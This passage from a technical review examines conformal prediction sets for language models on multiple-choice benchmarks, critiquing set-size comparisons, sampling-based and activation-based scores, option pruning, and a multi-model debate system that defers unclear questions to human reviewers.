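The third problem is that the two added options are never correct. As calculated earlier, a guesser who leaves them out needs an average of 3.6 options for 90% coverage, instead of 5.4. Falcon-7B and MPT-7B are close to this guesser. Their accuracy is about that of random choice among four options, and their sets average 3.75 and 3.57 options. They had apparently learned little more than to ignore the last two options, perhaps from the solved examples in the prompt.

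InternLM-7B's prediction sets on the summaries averaged 4.47 options. Only four options on each question could be correct, so the sets must have included an average of at least 0.47 options that are never correct. This explains how InternLM-7B could be ten points more accurate than Falcon-7B and still have larger sets.

"I don't know" is a particularly awkward option because it is reasonable for an unsure model to give it some probability, but the benchmark penalizes this. Yi-6B made it the top answer on nearly 6% of the MMLU and dialogue questions. Without the two added options, Yi-6B's average set size over the five tasks fell from 2.36 to 1.89, the same average as Llama-2-70B and DeepSeek-67B, which are more than ten times its size. Ye and colleagues considered this tie a drawback and argued that more options allow a more accurate measurement of uncertainty. Their argument would be convincing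 if the added options were sometimes correct, but they never are, so they separate the models partly by how much probability each one gives to answers that cannot be right.

Coverage was probably also unequal in the run without these options, though Ye and colleagues give no coverage figures for it. MPT-7B's average set size grew from 3.57 to 3.74 even though it had fewer options to choose from. For a model that is close to guessing among four options, an average of 3.74 corresponds to coverage of about 94%.

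### Larger models and instruction tuning

The evidence that larger models can be less certain has the same problems. Ye and colleagues cite comparisons of Qwen-7B with Qwen-1.8B on MMLU, Yi-34B with Yi-6B on HellaSwag, and Qwen-72B with Qwen-14B on the dialogues and on CosmosQA. In these comparisons, the larger model's sets were bigger by 0.02 to 0.16 options on average. Without the two added options, only the CosmosQA difference remains, with 1.52 options for Qwen-72B and 1.41 for Qwen-14B. Both models answer more than 91% of those questions correctly, so a single answer would have met the coverage target for either. Over all five tasks, Qwen-72B had smaller sets than Qwen-14B even in the headline figures, 2.06 against 2.17.

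The claim about instruction tuning is harder to assess. Ye and colleagues tested the tuned models both in their own chat format and with the plain prompt used for the untuned models. In many of the comparisons accuracy also fell, so larger sets are unsurprising. Lower accuracy can't explain the results for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B with the plain prompt, where tuning raised accuracy but still enlarged the sets.

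This may be a real effect. But a model trained to admit ignorance might give "I don't know" more probability, and if tuning made the probabilities more extreme, the APS sets would grow as described above. The results for tuned models are averages over both scores with all six options, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart. Repeating the comparison with LAC, four options and equal coverage would be simple.

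### Set sizes of later models

Two studies from 2025 report set sizes for somewhat newer models. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (Ye, 2025) tested models on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version in which most questions have ten options. This Ye is not the one who led the 2024 benchmark. Coverage was almost the same for every model, which makes the set sizes easier to compare.

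| Model | MMLU, 90% target | MMLU-Pro, 90% target | MMLU-Pro, 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.98 | 6.00 | 1.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.98 | 6.58 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.07 | 6.78 | 1.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.94 | 7.86 | 3.39 |
| *Guessing* | *3.6* | *9.0* | *5.0* |

On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B has the smallest sets at the 90% target and Qwen2.5-7B at the 50% target. The 2024 benchmark found the same order for the three Llama-2 models at every α from 0.05 to 0.3, but those models differ greatly in ability. When two models are close in ability, their ranking by set size can depend on the chosen coverage, so reporting several targets is safer.

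Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, tested six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and reported that better models had smaller sets at the same coverage. They describe this as a clear general pattern and do not examine exceptions. Still, we would expect this pattern if the 2024 exceptions came mostly from the benchmark's design.

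### Counting answers when the probabilities are hidden

The methods in both 2025 studies are designed to work without the model's probabilities. Many commercial models return only text, so users cannot see the logits of the option letters. They can instead ask the same question many times, with the model choosing its words at random according to their probabilities, and count how often each option comes up. LAC then uses one minus this frequency as its score, in place of one minus the probability. The coverage guarantee still holds, as it does for any score, provided the calibration questions and the new ones are sampled in the same way.

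Ye and colleagues tried this on MMLU with 50 samples per question. To check the method, they also ran the open model Qwen-72B with and without access to its probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sampled | 81.8% | 90.4% | 1.65 |
| GPT-3.5, sampled | 63.0% | 90.0% | 3.05 |
| Qwen-72B, sampled | 70.3% | 90.5% | 2.43 |
| Qwen-72B, logits | 73.6% | 93.3% | 2.33 |

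They concluded that the approximation was high quality. The difference in set size was only 0.10, but the sampled version also had nearly 3 points less coverage, so the gap at equal coverage would probably be larger. Sampling also lowered accuracy by about 3 points, because when two options have similar probabilities, the less likely one will sometimes come up more often in 50 draws.

Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculated in *API Is Enough* that estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 9,604 samples per question. With 50 samples, the margin of error for an option with a true probability of one half is about 14 points, and with 20 samples it is about 22. They point out that conformal prediction needs only the order of the scores. Sampling noise sometimes changes this order, which makes the sets larger but does not affect the guarantee.

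If the model answers with a single letter, the samples are random draws from the probabilities that the logits give, so their frequencies only estimate those probabilities. Sampling can add information when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the final answer depends on which line of reasoning it takes. The 2025 studies limited the multiple-choice output to one token, so they tested sampling only as a substitute for logits.

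### Options that never come up

With 20 samples, a frequency can take only 21 values, and many options have a frequency of zero. These options get a score of 1, the highest possible, so the prediction set can still grow to include them.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions with four options each, and on 12 of them the correct option never came up in 20 samples, so its score is 1. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Only 87 scores are below 1, so the threshold is 1 and every option qualifies. If a new question gets 15 votes for A, 5 for B and none for C or D, its set still contains all four options. With α = 0.15, the threshold is the 85th smallest score, which is at most 0.95. An option then needs at least one vote, so the set excludes C and D.

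A user can still ask for any error rate, because the exam lists the options the model never chose. But those options all enter the prediction set together. In the example, coverage jumps from about 87% to 100%, so the method can't achieve the 90% the user wanted.

This probably explains an odd pattern in the results of *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used 20 samples per question on MMLU and two medical collections, MedMCQA and MedQA. These are some of its average set sizes.

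| Model and exam | α = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedMCQA | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.45 | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedQA | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 3.89 | 3.32 | 2.83 | 2.14 | 1.53 | 1.04 |

The Qwen models' large sets more likely reflect overconfidence than higher uncertainty, which Ke and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. If a model gives the same answer in nearly every sample, the correct option gets no votes whenever the model is wrong, and the method has to return every option until α exceeds the share of such questions. On this reading, the correct answer appeared in none of the 20 samples for between 50% and 60% of the MedQA questions. Counting votes showed hardly anything about the Qwen model's second choice, but its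 logits would still have ranked all four options.

Ye and colleagues avoided frequencies of zero by applying a softmax to the frequencies. This has a useful effect that they do not discuss. With six options and a softmax temperature of 1, an option with no votes gets a probability of 0.130 if all the samples agree and 0.137 if they split evenly between two other options. The threshold can fall between these two values, which adds unchosen options to the prediction sets for disputed questions but not for unanimous ones. Unchosen options on the same question remain tied.

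### Breaking ties with entropy and similarity

Su and colleagues designed a score specifically to separate answers with equal frequencies:

s = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S.

F is the answer's frequency. H is the entropy of the question's sampled answers divided by the logarithm of the number of samples, so it is the same for every answer to that question. S uses word vectors to measure how similar in meaning the answer is to the most frequent one, and does not apply to the most frequent answer itself. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are chosen on separate validation questions.

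For example, suppose A gets 12 of 20 votes and B and C get 4 each, so the entropy term H is 0.32. If both weights are 0.5 and the similarity to A is 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, the scores are −0.44 for A, −0.34 for B and −0.14 for C. The similarity term breaks the tie between B and C. On exam questions, comparing answers this way makes sense only if it uses the text of the options, since the letters themselves have no meaning.

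Because of the entropy term, answers with the same frequency and similarity can score differently on different questions. Suppose that on another question A gets 16 votes and B gets 4, so B has the same frequency as before, and its similarity is again 0.6. H falls to 0.17, which lowers B's score to −0.42. At a threshold of −0.40, the prediction set for the second question contains both A and B, while the set for the first contains only A.

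The question with more divided answers therefore gets the smaller set. Su and colleagues found on trivia questions that the correct answer was more often missing from the samples when the entropy was high, so adding options to those sets is less likely to help. Giving such questions smaller sets is a reasonable way to reduce the average set size, but it could mislead someone who reads a small set as a sign of confidence.

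Su and colleagues tested the score with Llama-2-13B on the same 16 MMLU subjects that Kumar and colleagues had used, with 20 samples and α = 0.2. They compared it with LAC on the logits and with a variant of APS that keeps the top probability and replaces the others with values based on rank. The score produced the smallest sets in nine subjects and tied for the smallest in three. Su and colleagues attribute the advantage to avoiding badly calibrated logits.

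This explanation is doubtful because the sampled letters come from the same logits. The entropy and similarity terms are a more likely source. On free-text trivia questions, dropping both terms raised the average set size from 4.27 to nearly 6.5. Either term could also be added to a logit-based score, and comparing that score with the sampling-based one would show whether sampling itself has any advantage.

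Tuning the weights may also have helped. Su and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 for each weight, or 1,681 combinations. In a subject with 100 questions, they used 50 for calibration, 25 for choosing the weights and 25 for testing. They chose the weights using thresholds from the same 50 calibration questions that set the final threshold, so strictly speaking the proof of coverage no longer applies. The effect is probably small, but choosing the weights before calibrating on fresh questions would remove it.

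Unlike the simple frequency score, the method of Su and colleagues gives an infinite score in calibration to a correct answer missing from the samples, and on new questions it allows only sampled answers into the set. This restriction is hard to avoid with free text, but on a multiple-choice exam it prevents the method from returning the full list unless every option was sampled. Coverage therefore can't exceed the share of questions on which the correct option was sampled at least once.

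### What the 2025 studies add

Ke and colleagues, Yang and Liu, and Ye (2025) all use one minus the frequency as their score. The theorem guarantees coverage for this score, so observing that coverage in an experiment mainly confirms that the code works and that the questions are exchangeable. The results comparing frequencies with logits are more useful.

Two of the studies measure this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yang and Liu found frequencies and logits about equally good. Averaged over six models, the difference ranged from 0.1 points in favour of logits on MedQA to 1.2 points in favour of frequencies on MMLU. Ke and colleagues found logits better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen2.5-3B on MMLU, where logits scored 0.78 and frequencies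 0.62.

Yang and Liu tested that model on MMLU too and got 0.63 for logits and 0.64 for frequencies. The two studies' results are close for frequencies but far apart for logits, which suggests that the two teams computed the logit version differently. AUROC also doesn't directly measure the size of the answer sets. Ke and colleagues compared the sets themselves on MedMCQA and found that coverage and set size changed more smoothly with logits. They recommend logits wherever available, which fits the jumps in the table above.

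Ke and colleagues describe their study as the first to apply conformal prediction to medical multiple-choice questions, but Kumar and colleagues had already included several medical subjects in 2023. The coverage results that Ke and colleagues report are also inconsistent. On MedMCQA with α = 0.1, they give miss rates of 14% for Llama-3.2-1B and between 13% and 20% for Llama-3.2-3B. With 2,000 questions, chance would explain a deviation of a few points at most from the 10% target. Elsewhere they give an average set size of 4.00 for the 3B model on the same exam at the same α, which conflicts with its miss rates because a set with all four options always contains the correct answer. The Qwen models have a miss rate of zero because their sets include every option, but Ke and colleagues present this as robust performance.

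Ye (2025) presents the method as a significance test. To get an option's p-value, Ye counts the calibration scores higher than the option's score, adds one, and divides the total by n + 1. The option stays in the set if its p-value is greater than α. Ye proves that this gives the same sets as the ordinary rule, so the paper contributes a different way of describing the method.

The proof works only without ties, but frequencies tie constantly. An option that never came up has the highest possible score, 1, so when only higher scores are counted, its p-value is 1/(n+1) and it is almost always excluded. In the example with 99 calibration questions, coverage would stay at around 88% even if a user asked for 90%. Ke and colleagues solve this by also counting equal scores. In Ye's experiments, the miss rates were just below the target α of 10%, between 8.8% and 9.9%, so ties cannot have been common,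 which is surprising for frequencies out of 20.

### Scores from inside the model

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, take their score from the model's internal activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is turned into probabilities for the next word. Wang and colleagues do this at every layer, once with the question and once without it:

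1. For each sampled answer, they compute the logarithm of its probability at each layer with the question, and subtract the same quantity without the question.
2. They add up these differences over all layers.
3. They rescale the totals so that the lowest among the samples for a question becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. They average the result with the answer's frequency, giving each the same weight.

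For example, if one layer gives the letter C a probability of 0.40 with the question and 0.10 without it, that layer contributes ln 4, or 1.39. A layer where the probability falls from 0.25 to 0.20 contributes −0.22. Subtracting the log probability without the question should also reduce any general preference for a particular letter.

In their main test, Wang and colleagues calibrated on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another. They compared their score with SConU-Pro, an earlier conformal method that uses only the model's outputs. Averaged over five open models, the miss rate fell from 14.4% with SConU-Pro to 11.9% with their score, and the average set size fell from 2.17 to 1.80. A method can always reduce one of these by increasing the other, so an improvement in both is good evidence that the new score ranks the answers better. The paper does not state the α for these averages, so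 it is unclear whether either method met its target.

When the calibration and test questions came from the same source, the gain was much smaller. On MedMCQA with α = 0.3, Qwen-2.5-7B's sets shrank from 1.70 to 1.63 options, and its miss rate fell from 23.2% to 22.6%. Wang and colleagues say that their score changes only the ranking and does not restore the guarantee when the calibration and test subjects differ. Their cross-subject comparison does not include a score based on frequency alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the activations.

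As written, the formula can also make the method drop the model's most consistent answers to multiple-choice questions before some less consistent ones. If all the samples give the same letter, the highest and lowest totals are equal, so the rescaled value is 0 and the combined score is only 0.5. An answer with 60% of the votes and the highest internal total gets 0.8.

Like Su and colleagues, Wang and colleagues exclude options that never appeared in the samples, and they note that this sets a minimum for α. This limit is unnecessary on a multiple-choice exam, because the method already requires full access to the model and the internal total for a letter does not depend on how often the letter was sampled. Computing that total directly for all ten options would remove both the minimum and the need to draw 50 samples per question.

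## Acting on the set: asking the model again or handing over to a person

A program that has to book a flight or submit an exam answer needs one option, but a prediction set may contain several. Some researchers ask the model again with only the options in the set. Others accept the answer when the set contains only one option and pass every other question to a person.

### Asking again with fewer options

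In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) first tested how removing wrong options affects accuracy. They gave each question in TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, 15 options, one of them correct. They removed wrong options at random, one at a time, and asked the question again after each removal. The accuracy of three small open models rose at nearly every step.

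A tester can remove only wrong options by knowing the right one. The researchers' method, conformal revision of questions (CROQ), relies on the prediction set instead:

1. Compute the prediction set, with a target coverage of 95%.
2. If the set is empty, has one option or has all of them, keep the model's first answer.
3. Otherwise delete the options outside the set, re-letter the rest from A, and put the shorter question to the model in a new prompt.
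4. Take the most probable letter as the final answer.

One MMLU question asks why multiple-choice questions are often easier than fill-in ones. The model first answered that multiple-choice questions check memorization rather than critical thinking. The prediction set contained that option and the correct one, that they provide more retrieval cues. When asked again with only these two options, the model chose the correct one.

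Deleting options and rescaling the old probabilities would leave the same option on top. Asking the model again can help only because it sometimes ranks the remaining options differently when the others are removed from the prompt.

Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest that the method occasionally lowers accuracy because the set can leave out the right answer, but this can't be the cause when the scores are the model's own probabilities. LAC drops the least likely options first, so if the right answer is missing from a set that isn't empty, another option had a higher probability and the model's first answer was already wrong. Pruning then keeps the model from correcting the error, because the second prompt no longer offers the right answer. The losses come from questions where the model's first answer was right and stayed in the set, but the model then switched. If the scores come from somewhere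 else, such as a second model, they may rank the options differently, and pruning can then remove a right first answer.

Whether pruning pays depends on how often the model is right on the shortened questions that still contain the correct answer. Vishwakarma and colleagues write the accuracy after pruning as

Σ r_k ρ_k f(k),

where r_k is the share of questions with k options in the set, ρ_k is the coverage of those sets, and f(k) is the model's accuracy on them when the correct answer is still there. For any one set size, f(k) must exceed the old accuracy divided by the coverage. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, had two-option sets on 23% of the standard MMLU questions. It got 70.3% of these right at first, and the sets covered 91.5%, so it needed 77% on the shortened questions to break even. It got 73%, and accuracy on this group fell to 66.9%. On a version of MMLU with ten options, the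 break-even point for two-option sets was 84% and the model got 87%. Removing eight options evidently helped it more than removing two.

The choice of α matters for the same reason. A very small α removes hardly any options, and a large one removes too many right answers or leaves the set empty. Across 16 values of α from 0.01 to 0.5, accuracy rose and then fell as α increased.

### A score trained to give smaller sets

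Smaller sets mean more pruning, so Vishwakarma and colleagues also trained a score for this purpose, called CP-OPT. A neural network with three layers takes the language model's logits for the options, together with its internal representation of the question, and outputs a new probability for each option. Training minimises

(average set size) + λ × (coverage − 0.95)² − (average log probability of the right answer),

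plus a small penalty on large network weights. An option is either in the set or out of it, which gives the training procedure no slope to follow. The researchers therefore replace each 0 or 1 with a smooth curve, 1/(1 + exp(−β(g − τ))), where g is the option's new probability and τ is a provisional threshold. After training they discard τ and compute the threshold on separate calibration questions, which preserves the coverage guarantee.

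They set β to 1, which makes the curve almost flat. With τ = 0.1, an option with probability 1 counts as 0.71 of an option, and one with probability 0 counts as 0.48. If one of four options has all the probability, the smoothed set size is 2.14. If the four share it equally, the smoothed size is 2.15, although the true sizes are 1 and 4. The first term can hardly have influenced the training, so most of the benefit probably came from the last term, the ordinary classification loss. Training the same network on that term alone would test this.

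The score shrank the sets, most for Gemma-2, a Google model that other researchers had tuned further. Its average set on the standard four-option MMLU fell from 2.94 options to 2.40, while Llama-3's fell only from 2.56 to 2.53. Some of the reductions came with lower coverage. On four-option TruthfulQA, Llama-3's sets shrank from 3.34 to 2.69, but coverage fell from 96.0% to 92.4%, below the target.

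The table gives accuracy before and after pruning with the trained score. In ToolAlpaca, the model has to pick the software function that fits a user's request.

| Questions | Options | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 64.0% → 63.7% | 70.3% → 69.3% | 68.4% → 69.6% |
| MMLU | 10 | 54.8% → 57.1% | 58.4% → 61.1% | 54.0% → 57.9% |
| MMLU | 15 | 52.0% → 54.8% | 53.5% → 58.2% | 50.8% → 51.3% |
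| TruthfulQA | 4 | 54.4% → 55.4% | 69.9% → 69.9% | 74.9% → 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 39.2% → 42.3% | 55.7% → 56.2% | 56.5% → 60.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 37.2% → 37.5% | 46.8% → 51.4% | 56.0% → 57.7% |
| ToolAlpaca | 4 | 91.5% → 91.8% | 92.6% → 92.5% | 93.5% → 93.6% |
| ToolAlpaca | 10 | 85.2% → 89.0% | 87.6% → 91.0% | 88.1% → 90.4% |
| ToolAlpaca | 15 | 81.4% → 88.7% | 86.0% → 90.0% | 88.1% → 89.4% |

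Accuracy rose in 23 of the 27 cases, and 13 of these gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was 7.2 points, for Llama-3 on ToolAlpaca with 15 options. With the models' own probabilities as scores, accuracy rose in 18 cases, by at most 6.4 points. Gemma-2's gain of 1.2 points on MMLU was the only significant change on four-option questions.

The larger gains are on questions to which the researchers had added options. For MMLU, they took these from other questions on the same topic. Going from four to ten options lowered the three models' accuracy on MMLU by 9 to 14 points, and pruning recovered about a quarter of that loss. MMLU-Pro is a better test because its questions come with ten options. Phi-3's accuracy there was 36.4% before pruning and rose by about one point, a relative improvement of 3%.

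Pruning can also save money. Vishwakarma and colleagues used a conformal set to choose which database tables to describe to GPT-4 before it wrote a query. The average number of tables fell from 7.3 to 2.7 and the cost fell by 45%. Accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 32.0% with every table included, a difference of one query in 200.

### Three models debate, and a person takes the unclear cases

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, used the set to decide whether a system should answer at all, much as earlier researchers had done with a robot that asks for help. (This Wang did not lead the work on internal activations described above.) The system combines three models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, and works as follows:

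1. Each model reasons about the question and writes down a probability for every option.
2. In each of three further rounds, each model sees a summary of the previous round's answers and states its probabilities again.
3. After every round, the system averages the three sets of probabilities and applies LAC, with a separate threshold for each round and subject.
4. If the set is a singleton, the system gives that answer. If it is larger, a person gets the question and the remaining options. If it is empty, the question goes to full manual review.

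The models write the probabilities as numbers in their replies, so the method needs no access to logits. When a reply was unreadable (0.77% of the time), the system gave every option the same probability.

The main test used 8,312 questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects, half of them for calibration. The researchers added two collections of four-option questions, LogiQA for logical reasoning and GPQA for graduate-level science. At α = 0.05, coverage was between 93.0% and 97.6% across all ten collections and four rounds. When they repeated the MMLU-Pro split 20 times, average coverage stayed between 94.4% and 95.6%.

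A second trio, with Amazon Nova Pro in place of Qwen-3, did less well in physics, with only 90.5% to 92.6% coverage. With about 650 questions in each half, chance would rarely produce a shortfall of 4.5 points, so the split or the scoring in that run may have been faulty.

The next table gives the results for the first trio at α = 0.05. Accuracy is for the majority vote after the debate, and set sizes are from the final round. "Answered" is the share of questions that reached a singleton in any round. The last two columns give the share of questions whose final set still held more than one option, among those where all three models agreed at the end.

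| Subject | Accuracy | Set size | Answered | Unanimous and wrong: flagged | Unanimous and right: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 66.7% | 6.91 | 6.2% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 80.0% | 3.84 | 52.6% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Health | 80.7% | 4.13 | 34.2% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Psychology | 82.3% | 2.45 | 54.1% | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Economics | 87.4% | 1.65 | 73.9% | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Chemistry | 88.6% | 1.81 | 78.8% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
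| Physics | 89.9% | 1.27 | 87.2% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 94.2% | 1.01 | 98.2% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| *All eight* | | | | *81.9%* | *31.9%* |

A guesser would need 9.5 of the ten options for 95% coverage, so even the law sets carry some information.

The last two columns address a weakness of debate. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 test questions, and on 24% of these they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. A system that stops when the models agree cannot catch such errors. After debate, the models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions in total, and the conformal sets flagged 480 of them. The sets also flagged about 1,100 of the 3,434 questions on which the models agreed on the right answer. About 4% of the unanimous answers that were not flagged were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

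The overall figure of 81.9% is partly an effect of mixing subjects. Law questions accounted for 162 of the 586 errors, but in law the sets flagged nearly every question, whether the model's answer was right or wrong, so sending every law question to a person would have worked almost as well. The sets separated right answers from wrong ones much better in chemistry and physics.

### Coverage is not accuracy among singletons

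A user who lets the system answer by itself wants to know how often those answers are right, but the coverage guarantee does not control this. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an extreme example with two options and a 90% coverage target. A method that returns both options in 90% of cases and only the wrong one in the other 10% meets the target, even though it is wrong every time it returns a single option.

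Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derived the error rate among singletons for two-option problems. An empty set is always a miss and a set with both options never is, so the remaining misses must all be wrong singletons. If coverage is exactly 1 − α,

error rate among singletons = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of singletons).

A user can estimate the share of singletons that are wrong without knowing any answers. If α = 0.05 and 1,000 new two-option questions produce 10 empty sets and 400 singletons, about 50 sets miss the correct answer. Ten of those are the empty sets, so about 40 of the 400 singletons, or 10%, are wrong. With more than two options, some misses fall in sets of intermediate size, so this calculation gives an upper limit instead.

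For the debate system in mathematics, 74.9% of the sets were singletons after the first round, so at most 6.7% of those could be wrong on average. The measured error rate was 3.6%. In law, only 1.5% of the sets were singletons, which puts the limit above 100%, so every one of them could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

Among questions that reached a singleton before the final round, accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 96.8% across the eight subjects. The largest advantage over stopping at agreement was in law, where accuracy was 90.0% with the conformal rule and 67.9% with the agreement rule. But the 90.0% is based on about 30 questions, and the agreement rule settled most of the exam, including many questions that the conformal rule left to a person. Wang and colleagues rightly call the advantage a selection effect rather than an improvement in reasoning.

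Singleton sets can also contain the right answer less often than the target rate. With Gemma-2's own probabilities on ten-option MMLU, Vishwakarma and colleagues measured 95.0% coverage overall but only 78.8% among singletons. The overall figure was higher because 42% of the sets included all ten options and so always contained the right answer.

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification for users who need a guarantee on the answers that the system gives alone. This method accepts the top answer only when its probability exceeds a cut-off. The user sets the cut-off on labelled calibration questions so that, with high confidence, accuracy among accepted answers reaches a chosen level. This takes a lot of data when the system accepts few questions. Certifying 95% accuracy with 95% confidence requires at least 59 accepted calibration questions, even if every answer is right.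 The debate system would have accepted only about 34 in law.

For users who want to keep the sets, *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) develops a method that controls the expected share of misses among the sets selected for being small.

### Stopping at the first singleton

The debate system answers as soon as any round produces a set with only one answer. Each round has its own valid threshold, so a user who decides in advance to read the set after, say, round three gets 95% coverage. The rule Wang and colleagues tested instead chooses the round by looking at the sets, and they state that the coverage guarantee does not extend to it.

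A question gets four chances to produce a wrong singleton. If the misses in the four rounds fell on different questions, up to 20% of questions could have a miss in some round, and the stopping rule might pick exactly the sets that missed the right answer. Singletons that first appeared in later rounds were less reliable in several subjects. In engineering, 96.9% of first-round singletons were right, compared with 70.0% of those that first appeared in the last round, although the last group had only about ten questions.

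A simple fix is to divide α by the number of rounds. With α = 0.0125 in each of the four rounds, the chance that any of the four sets misses the right answer is at most 5%, however the system chooses among them. But this system's sets become very large when α is that small.

### Compared with a plain confidence threshold

Wang and colleagues also tested whether three simpler rules, each of which accepts or defers based on one number, would catch the same errors. The first accepts the top answer if its averaged probability is at least 0.95. The other two use cut-offs, one on the top probability and one on the entropy, tuned so that, where possible, 95% of accepted calibration answers were right.

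| Rule | Unanimous and wrong: flagged | Unanimous and right: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Tuned cut-off on top probability | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Tuned cut-off on entropy | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The conformal sets did slightly better than the tuned cut-offs on both measures. Compared with the fixed cut-off of 0.95, which needs no calibration data, they caught about 15 more errors but sent about 175 more right answers to a person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. In mathematics, the fixed cut-off was a much better safeguard. It flagged 21 of the 35 unanimous errors and about 40 right answers, whereas the conformal sets flagged 4 errors and 4 right answers.

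Wang and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction is not clearly better at catching errors, and that its distinct value lies in the coverage guarantee and the list of remaining options. The guarantee is less distinctive than they suggest, because a confidence threshold can have one too. This follows from a score that Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed to produce more singletons. For each question, their method picks the set that minimises

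(1 if the set has more than one option) + λ × (number of options) − η × (probability covered),

and conformal calibration then determines η. A second option costs 1 + λ but a third costs only λ, so sets tend to jump from one option to several. In the researchers' illustration with ten options, the set grows from one option straight to seven. In their experiments on images and multiple-choice questions, the score produced more singletons, sometimes by over 20%, with little change in average set size.

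If λ is 0, every option after the second adds no penalty. The set then contains only the top answer if its probability passes a cut-off, and all the options otherwise. This is a confidence threshold with a conformal guarantee that, on average, the system answers wrongly by itself on at most a share α of all questions. Ordinary conformal sets also give this guarantee.

Unlike a threshold, a prediction set gives the reviewer a shortlist, but the debate system's lists were often long. The final sets in engineering average 3.84 options overall, and about half contain only one, so the sets that go to a person hold six or seven of the ten options on average. In law they hold about seven. Lists of that length save little work. The experiments involved no human reviewers, so they do not show whether the lists make people faster or more accurate. A list could also mislead, because a reviewer who trusts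 it will not look for a right answer that the method has dropped.

### When the models are more accurate than the target

The debate system flagged so few errors in mathematics because its accuracy was 94.2%. The top answers alone nearly reached 95% coverage, so few other options had to be included. In the final round, a second option entered the set only if its averaged probability was at least 0.26, and when three models agree on a wrong answer, another option seldom has a probability that high.

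At α = 0.10 the models were more accurate than the target required, and some sets were empty. The average mathematics set had 0.92 options after the first round and 0.98 after the last, so at least 8% of the questions had an empty set at first and at least 2% did at the end. At this α, an option needed a probability of 0.874 to stay in the set. If the averaged probabilities for a question were 0.6 and 0.4, a person would receive both options at α = 0.05, but the set would be empty at α = 0.10.

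The system treats an empty set as an anomaly and triggers a full review. In this case the models merely disagree, and the reviewer loses a useful list of two answers because the user asked for less coverage. CROQ handles empty sets more sensibly by keeping the model's first answer, but this treats an uncertain answer like a confident one.

*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) describes two general remedies for empty sets. The quick one fills them with an ordinary classifier's answer. The more careful one gradually lowers the probability cut-offs until no set is empty, adding as few extra options as possible. This can bring back both options for a question like the one above, so it suits a system that hands unclear cases to people.

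### When the models are confidently wrong

Asking for more coverage avoids empty sets, but at α = 0.01 the debate system produced large ones. Its law sets averaged 8.59 options after the first round and 9.20 after each later round. Psychology sets grew from 5.97 to 8.66. Mathematics sets shrank from 3.25 to 2.58, then grew to 4.03 in the last round. In all three subjects, accuracy was higher after the debate than before it.

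The threshold at α = 0.01 depends on the worst 1% of calibration questions. Debate moves the probabilities towards the answer the models agree on. When they agree on a wrong answer, the right one gets a probability close to zero and a score close to 1. Once such questions make up more than 1% of the calibration set, the threshold is almost 1, and nearly every option on every question enters the prediction set. The same happens with sampled answers when the right option never comes up.

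For a set to be informative, α should therefore be smaller than the model's error rate, or the method starts to discard right answers. It also has to be larger than the share of questions on which the right answer gets almost no probability. For the debate system in mathematics, that leaves values between roughly 1% and 6%.

For a strong model on an easy exam, there may be no value of α that gives useful shortlists. If a model answers 98% of the questions correctly and is completely confident in its errors on the other 2%, the sets are singletons or empty at α = 0.05 and contain every option at α = 0.01. No value in between works either, because when the model is wrong, its probabilities don't help identify the right answer. Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect. If the key is wrong on 2% of the questions, a good model will give the keyed answers on those questions almost no probability,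 so α = 0.01 won't give useful shortlists even if the model makes no mistakes.

Asking such a model again also helps little. On four-option ToolAlpaca, where the three small models were already 91% to 93% accurate, between 84% and 95% of the sets were singletons, and pruning changed accuracy by less than half a point. Many exams that were hard in 2025 are now easy for the best models. Testing these methods on the best models requires harder questions, which they get wrong more often while still giving the right answer some probability.

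## Letting the model write the options: robots that ask for help

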